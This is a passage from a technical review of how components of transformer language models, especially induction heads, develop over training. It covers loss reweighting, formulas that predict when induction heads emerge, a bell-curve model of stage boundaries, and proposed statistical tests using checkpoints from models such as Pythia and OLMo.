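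The gaps appear only when the patterns differ in strength. The shared first phase also requires heads that start almost alike and one pattern that is worth learning first. The heads in both models work in parallel, so neither the gaps nor the shared phase depends on one head using another's output.

A consistent order across training runs is therefore weaker evidence that later patterns depend on earlier ones than it may seem. If some patterns are much stronger than others, every run will learn them in the same order, even when the later ones don't build on the earlier ones. But the heads that learn each pattern will differ from run to run. The small language model partly fits this description, since the same types of head recur across seeds but in different positions.

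Training steps and the amount of text seen normally increase together, so a head that forms late may need more examples rather than more time, as the last row of the table suggests. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and looked for heads that link words according to the grammar of the sentence. These heads appeared sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. Each result comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out text, so training time may still have had some effect.

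Catteau and colleagues also analysed the signal-finding task with a fixed amount of data. As the dataset grew, the best solution included the strongest feature first and then weaker ones, each at its own threshold. This order doesn't depend on the path the optimiser takes. For the first feature, they showed that the same curvature of the loss determines both the time and the amount of data needed to learn it, at least in a limiting case.

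They also found that heads can become different without taking on different roles. With limited data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the two heads separated by fitting random noise in the examples, while their overlap with the real features stayed the same. So when the curves for two heads drift apart, researchers still need to check whether the heads do different things.

### Moving the induction circuit by reweighting the text

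These theories suggest that a pattern should develop sooner if it counts for more in the loss. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this with the induction circuit of the 3-million-weight language model:

1. They measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token in part of the training text.
2. They gave each token a score along the second main direction in these responses, which separates repeated sequences from other tokens, especially word endings.
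3. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most typical of repeated sequences by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens on the other side kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight.
4. They trained four new models with each of the four weightings.

The scored text was enough for only about 4,000 training steps, so the models read it several times over about 20,000 steps. The models with a weight of 1 reread the same text, so they are a fair comparison.

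Induction heads hardly formed with a weight of 0, even long after the usual time. With a weight of 2 or 4, attention to the correct earlier token rose sooner and ended higher. Models with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Wang and Murfet describe their method as a way to speed up or delay the circuit's formation, but they show the delay less clearly than the speed-up. A weight of 0 removes the strongest examples, and they didn't try a weight between 0 and 1. A weaker signal might delay the circuit, or might prevent it from forming if the signal is below some threshold.

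The other token patterns changed much less. Wang and Murfet compared the heads' responses in one model for each weighting. With a weight of 0, the responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets shifted somewhat. With a weight of 2 or 4, the responses to all patterns stayed fairly similar to those at a weight of 1. Wang and Murfet describe and plot these shifts but don't give numbers for their size.

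Speeding up the circuit also raised the final loss on the original text. The model with a weight of 1 ended with the lowest loss, and the one with a weight of 0 ended with the highest. The loss curve for a weight of 2 separated from the normal curve around the time the induction circuit usually forms, and the curve for a weight of 4 separated earlier.

The small shifts in other patterns suggest that the induction circuit can develop earlier or not at all without much effect on the rest of the model. But the experiment provides less evidence about how the parts of the circuit depend on one another. The previous-token heads changed in much the same way as the induction heads. They may have developed less because the induction heads weren't there to use their output, or because both kinds of head had lost the examples they learn from.

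### Predicting when induction heads form

General training settings can also affect when a component develops. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million weights, varying the batch size (the number of text passages in each update) and the context length (the number of tokens in each passage). They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, for a total of 35 models.

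For each checkpoint, they took the highest prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted the curve with three straight lines, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau, and used the first bend as the date of emergence. The number of updates before this point is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context length. Pythia models use $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, which gives

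$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13 \times 113} \approx 390.$$

That is about 820 million tokens. The estimate is for the start of the rise, so it is consistent with the sharp increase in induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt saw around step 1,000.

By this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 23%, and doubling the context length reduces it by 35%. But each update then covers twice as much text, so the model reads 55% more tokens before the heads form in the first case and 30% more in the second.

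The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986, which overstates the fit. The number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$, and $B$ and $C$ are known in advance. Their product ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so the correlation would be high even if the predictions of $U$ were mediocre. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the other seven. In these tests, the formula usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation, which is still a good result.

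Model size had no detectable effect. The estimated exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125, so increasing size from 50 million to 6.9 billion weights could still make a difference of almost a factor of two in either direction. All the Pythia models share the same batch size and context length, so the evidence for the largest models comes from only one combination of settings.

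Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition made the induction score rise faster and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. This may still be compatible with Wang and Murfet's result, because a steeper curve reaches any given height sooner, even if it starts to rise at the same step. The estimated effect was also in the direction of an earlier start, so a larger experiment might detect an effect.

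To control repetition more precisely, Aoyama and colleagues also generated text from the frequencies of real word pairs. They varied how often a token came back after appearing in a pair, and how reliably the same partner then followed it. The induction score was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. When the same partner followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often the first token came back.

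The score of the best head always rose before the model became accurate at continuing repeated sequences. At least part of this gap comes from how accuracy is measured, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that later components were not yet able to use the head's output. A prediction counts as accurate only if the correct token ranks first, so accuracy stays the same if that token moves from last place to second. In the example that Aoyama and colleagues plot, the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the head's score.

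The formula predicts only when the best induction head in each model will form, so it can't predict how far apart two induction heads will form. But it does identify a cause of shared timing, since batch size and context length, like the learning rate, affect every component. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch size also shifted the timing of grammar-related attention.

### How independent are the components?

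Reweighting the text and changing the batch size are weak tests of whether components develop independently, because both can affect many components directly. Training in phases comes closer to delaying a single component, but Han and Ghoshdastidar did this in one-layer models with only two sets of trainable weights.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues had already used a more direct method on a two-layer model that matches images to labels. They held some of the network's activations fixed throughout training and watched how the rest of the induction circuit developed. This let them separate the three subcircuits behind the sudden drop in the loss.

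How independently two components develop seems to depend on how they are connected. When one acts on the other's output, this dependence can prevent learning altogether, as in the phased training of attention before output. Heads in the same layer can often learn alone, but each changes how much error remains for the others, so the times at which they develop are still linked. Circuits for different patterns in the text look the most independent, although the evidence for this is mainly Wang and Murfet's comparison of small models, one per weighting.

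The theories of parallel heads apply best to the two staggered induction heads in the small language model. Head 1:6 may have formed later because 1:7 left it little to improve, or because its own patterns take longer to learn, and the theories are compatible with both explanations. Training the same model again with 1:7 switched off from the start could help decide between them. If 1:6 then formed earlier with the same specialisation, 1:7 had probably delayed it. If it formed at the usual time, its patterns would be the more likely cause. The researcher would also have to check that 1:6 hadn't taken over 1:7's role.

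## When do staggered local changes still form a stage of the whole network?

Staggered changes can form a whole-network stage even if no two components change at the same step. Most of the changes have to fall within one period, with a quiet stretch before the next period of change. The necessary length of the quiet stretch depends on how long each change takes and how spread out the changes are.

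### Adding up bell curves

The following is a toy model, not a description of any real network. Each component has one measured quantity that rises once during training, along an S-shaped curve. Its rate of change is then a bell curve around the midpoint of the rise, $t_i$. Let $w$ be the width of the bell, meaning its standard deviation, so that about two thirds of the rise happens within $w$ steps of the midpoint. If the whole-network measure is the sum of the components' quantities, its rate of change is

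$$R(t) = \sum_i \frac{a_i}{w\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(t-t_i)^2/2w^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the size of component $i$'s rise. A boundary between two stages is a trough in $R$, where the total levels off before it starts to climb faster again.

A bell curve bends downward within $w$ of its centre and upward further out. If two changes of equal size have midpoints more than $2w$ apart, both curves bend upward halfway between them, so their sum has a dip there. If the midpoints are closer, both curves bend downward there and the sum has a single peak. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) uses this argument to prove a result that dates back to 1904, and applies it to the heights of young American adults. The average heights of men and women differ by 5.2 inches, which is less than twice the standard deviation within each sex, so the combined distribution has one peak.

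Just beyond $2w$, the dip is too shallow to find in a noisy curve:

| Distance between midpoints | Depth of the dip |
|---|---|
| $2w$ or less | None |
| $2.2w$ | 3% |
| $2.5w$ | 13% |
| $3w$ | 36% |
| $4w$ | 73% |

Changes of unequal size have to be further apart to produce a dip. If one of them makes up 70% of the total, they must be more than about $2.7w$ apart.

With many components, the scatter of the midpoints matters more than the width of each change. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of $s$, the variances add, and the total has a width of $\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. Suppose that each change has a width of 500 steps and the midpoints have a spread of 3,000. The total then has a width of

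$$\sqrt{500^2 + 3{,}000^2} \approx 3{,}040 \text{ steps}.$$

If every component changed instantly, the width would be 3,000, which is almost the same. We can therefore infer very little from the whole network's curve about how sharp the local changes are.

Now suppose the same components change in two waves, centred at steps 8,000 and 20,000, with a spread of 1,000 steps in the midpoints of each wave. Each wave is about 1,120 steps wide, so the centres are nearly 11 widths apart. Almost nothing changes around step 14,000, so the total has a long plateau. This plateau is a clear boundary for the whole network, even though every head may have its own midpoint.

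Two equal waves have a trough between them only if their centres are more than $2\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$ apart, and the trough is clear when they are about $3\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$ apart. If later changes take proportionally longer, the same calculation works with the logarithm of the step in place of the step itself.

A trough can also appear by chance. If the midpoints fall at random with a spread of 3,000 steps, some will bunch together. Near the middle of the period, the total's rate of change typically deviates from the smooth curve by about 46% with 16 components, 15% with 144 and 2% with 10,000. A small network is therefore more likely to show a false boundary than a large one. Repeat runs are the best protection against this. Schilling and colleagues describe a similar case from 1914, when 175 college students lined up by height and their heights showed two peaks, even though all of them were men.

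When components' curves move in opposite directions, their total can have a boundary that no single component has. Suppose one component's quantity rises with a midpoint at step 5,000 and another's falls by the same amount with a midpoint at step 5,500. The total rises until step 5,250 and then falls back. Hoogland and colleagues' rule would put a boundary at this peak, although neither component's curve has a turning point there.

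The Fisher trace of the whole network is exactly the sum of its components' traces, as long as the units stay fixed. The learning coefficient may not add up this way, because components can overlap or back each other up. It can therefore keep changing during a gap between two waves if the components are still changing how they work together, so the $2w$ rule is only a guide to what to look for in the learning coefficient.

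### Sharp changes under smooth totals

The loss is an average over tokens, so it obeys the sum exactly if tokens or skills take the place of components. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns discrete skills, which they call quanta, roughly in order of how often the text requires them. If the $k$-th skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and takes a time inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss after $S$ steps approaches its limit like

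$$S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

In one experiment, a small network trained on 500 subtasks, each of which involved determining whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The $2w$ rule suggests that only early boundaries would be visible in such a model. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value used in that test, the second skill takes 2.6 times as long as the first, but the eleventh takes only 14% longer than the tenth. If each drop were as wide as 10% of the steps taken so far, at most the first seven drops could be distinguished from their neighbours.

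Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove a similar result in which the units that change are actual parts of the network. A two-layer network learns to imitate a sum of many functions, of which the $p$-th has strength $p^{-\beta}$. Each neuron that the network ends up using makes almost no progress for a long time, then quickly converges to one of the functions. The network learns the $p$-th function in a time proportional to $p^\beta$, and the total error falls smoothly as $t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}$, which is $1/t$ for $\beta = 1$. The proof assumes that the inputs are random and that the functions depend on perpendicular directions, which helps keep the neurons from interfering with one another. Attention heads may interfere much more.

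The largest study of this kind is of tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a validation set. They then approximated the rate at which the average loss $L$ falls as

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(t-\tau)\, d\tau,$$

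where $p$ is the distribution of midpoints and $g$ is the average shape of a token's change. This is the toy model with one common bell for every token. The shape was much the same for tokens learned early and late, and the formula closely matched the actual rate.

The distribution of midpoints declined roughly as a power law, with many tokens learned early, progressively fewer later, and no second wave. This would explain why a large model's loss curve usually has no visible boundary after the start of training, even if the model learns many individual tokens suddenly.

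The evidence that tokens improve at different times is stronger than the evidence that each one improves suddenly. Each fit allows only one main change per token, and the fits can add up to the right total even if many tokens improve in several steps. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens falls at several points as Pythia models get larger, which suggests that predicting a token usually takes more than one skill.

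An average can also hide opposite changes. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested subject–verb agreement in ten seeds of each Pythia model with 14 million to 410 million weights. At first, the models favored "is" over "are" after any subject. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects such as "the athletes" and fell just as sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in "the athlete near the bikes". The average over all sentence types improved only gradually.

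Splitting the loss by token can't separate two skills that affect the same token. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split it by direction in the space of weights:

1. At intervals during training, they find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, keeping each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.
2. For each token and direction, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from the weights' movement along that direction.
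3. They add up these contributions over training and group tokens whose curves look alike.

One test of the method used a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered which digit of the answer each token was, but not whether that digit required a carry. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens required a carry, compared with 97% in a group found by splitting by direction.

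In the same model, 35.5% of the groups had a hidden breakthrough, meaning that their fastest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. No group based on ordinary loss curves had one. But even a gradual curve has a fastest acceleration, so this figure is better evidence of different timing than of sharp changes. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would help. The method also worked on a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. In one direction, the curves for two kinds of noun phrase moved in opposite ways, so their changes partly cancelled out.

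All these sums treat skills as separate contributions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for leaving out how skills build on one another. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, compare both cases. They first trained a network on 64 separate tasks that occurred with different frequencies. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. They then used 32 tasks, each combining a private computation with one that all the tasks shared. In the example they plot, the loss dropped to a plateau when the network learned the private part and dropped again when it learned the shared part.

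A shared prerequisite can create a stage boundary for a whole system, because every task that needs it can improve at the same time. In a transformer, an early component whose output many later components use could have the same effect.

### A test for coinciding boundaries

A researcher could test whether a large model has such boundaries by measuring its components separately and checking whether their boundaries cluster more than expected by chance. The procedure below is only a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

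1. Measure every component at every checkpoint, in fixed units.
2. Place boundaries on each curve with one rule and one amount of smoothing.
3. Count the boundaries in each short window of training, and note the largest count.
4. Shift each component's curve earlier or later by its own random amount, keeping its shape, and repeat the count.
5. Repeat step 4 thousands of times, and see how often chance produces a count as large as the real one.

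The comparison in steps 4 and 5 is needed because chance clusters are larger than one might expect. If 144 components have one boundary each, scattered at random over 100 windows, the average window contains 1.4 boundaries. Yet at least one window contains six or more in about 30% of trials, and eight or more in only about 1%.

The size of the shifts also matters. Networks change faster early in training, so most components will have early boundaries whether or not they affect one another. If the shifts can move a boundary anywhere in training, this shared tendency will look like clustering. Limiting them to, say, 30% of the step number in either direction is better. This tests whether boundaries coincide more closely than expected from each component's approximate timing alone.

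A shared trend, like the one in Pythia-1B, can also make curves turn together. Researchers can remove it by subtracting the median curve of the other components of the same type. But if every head does change at step 8,000, this also removes the stage they are looking for, so the test is worth running both with and without the trend. Clustering that survives the subtraction suggests that a group of components has its own timing, while clustering that disappears could come from a stage of the whole network or from an outside cause such as the learning rate.

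Repeat training runs can help show whether components change at the same time because they affect one another or because they share a cause. Components in different runs can't influence one another, but they share the learning-rate schedule and the general statistics of the text. If stage boundaries coincide as often between runs as within a run, the schedule or the text is enough to explain their timing. If they coincide more often within a run, the components probably affect one another, or something happened to that whole run, such as a sudden jump in its loss. The smaller Pythia models, each trained with ten seeds, would allow this comparison.

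Measuring every component on the same text can create coincidences, because a checkpoint that happens to do badly on that text can put a false peak in all the curves at once. Ji and colleagues drew separate random directions for each component but measured all 144 on the same bracket strings. Measuring half of the components on different strings would show whether any coincidence depends on the sample.

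Independent false boundaries are less of a problem for the test, because they scatter and mostly weaken a real cluster. They matter more for claims about single components. OLMo-7B has 1,056 heads and MLPs, so if each has a 5% probability of appearing to belong to a cluster by chance, about 53 will. The strictest correction divides the 5% by 1,056, and a test at that level needs more than 21,000 random shifts. A less strict option limits the expected share of false members among the components reported.

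Once a cluster of components stands out, the researcher should measure its members jointly, as with the two induction heads in the small language model. Subtracting the separate coefficients from the joint one at each checkpoint would show when the interaction changes. Pythia-1B has 10,296 possible pairs of components and far more groups of three or more, so nobody could measure them all. The researcher should choose groups using one run or set of texts and test them on another, because a group chosen for its coincidences will show the same coincidences if tested on the same data.

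### Which unit to follow

The result can depend on whether the curves describe heads, layers, circuits or learned features, because each unit hides some kinds of change:

| Unit | What its curve can miss |
|---|---|
| Head or MLP | A role that several components share or pass on |
| Layer | Heads in the layer that change at different times |
| Circuit | Components that join or leave, and their other work |
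| Learned feature | A feature that splits, merges or changes direction |

A layer's curve is an average over its heads, so the arithmetic of bell curves applies to it too. If each head's change has a width of 500 steps and the midpoints within a layer have a spread of 1,500 steps, the layer's change has a width of about 1,580 steps. Two such layers centred 2,500 steps apart would merge into one peak, although two single heads with the same gap would be easy to tell apart. Starting with heads and combining them later is therefore better than starting with layers.

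A researcher following a circuit through training can track a fixed set of heads or, like Tigges and colleagues, identify the heads that fill each role anew at every checkpoint. If one head takes over a role from another, the curves for the fixed heads change, while the curve for the role may stay flat. Both results can be correct, but a list of boundaries shouldn't mix them.

A learned feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents some property of the text. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary of directions on these vectors. Dictionaries trained separately on each checkpoint won't order or divide up the features in the same way, so researchers have to match features between checkpoints, and a failed match looks like a feature that has disappeared. Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint would show how many matches fail when the model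 hasn't changed. Using a single dictionary from the final model avoids the matching, but that dictionary can't represent features that disappeared before training ended.

In theory, the sum rule can hold for features even where it fails for heads. Ji and colleagues show that features' contributions to the learning coefficient add up if each feature constrains the model's predictions in its own way and these constraints are independent. The rule can fail when features overlap, and a feature that a probe can read but that later layers don't use may not constrain the predictions at all.

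Some evidence suggests that the natural units of development span the weights of several components. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss both by directions that combine many weights and by single weights. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of groups when they used directions, but in only 1.9% when they used single weights. They didn't test whole heads or layers, which lie somewhere in between.

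Heads and MLPs are still the most practical place to start, because they keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next and there are few enough of them to manage. If a researcher tracked 100,000 features and 1% of the curves showed a false boundary, they would have to rule out 1,000 false boundaries before asking whether any real ones coincide.

### What the saved checkpoints can resolve

Pythia has checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. To see two changes as separate, a researcher needs at least one pair of consecutive checkpoints between them with no change from one to the next. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, instantaneous changes less than 1,000 steps apart never leave such a pair, and changes at least 2,000 steps apart always do. For spacings between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, it depends on where the changes fall relative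 to the checkpoints.

The limit matters most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the best candidate for a shared boundary in Pythia, where all the changes fall between two consecutive checkpoints. The test with shifted curves fails there because it can't shift a curve by less than the spacing between checkpoints.

OLMo is even less suitable for studying early development. As Aoyama and colleagues point out, its first checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have formed. Their formula predicts that the heads start forming at about 820 million tokens in Pythia and, because each OLMo update covers roughly twice as much text, at between 1.1 and 1.3 billion in OLMo. OLMo's checkpoints can show how induction heads change later, but not whether they first appeared together.

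Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints of their own models within the first billion tokens, starting at 250,000 tokens and spacing them further apart as training went on. Kangaslahti and colleagues took measurements every 20 steps but warn that such fine spacing may be too expensive for larger models.

If only the early period needs closely spaced checkpoints, researchers can repeat just that part of training. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so repeating the first 2,000 takes 1.4% of the original computation. Saving a checkpoint every 20 steps would give 100 checkpoints, enough to separate changes 40 steps apart. The repeat run should keep the original text order and the full run's learning-rate schedule, since a schedule shortened to 2,000 steps could move the stage boundaries. To study a later change, researchers could resume training from the nearest earlier checkpoint, provided that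 the developers also saved the optimiser state.
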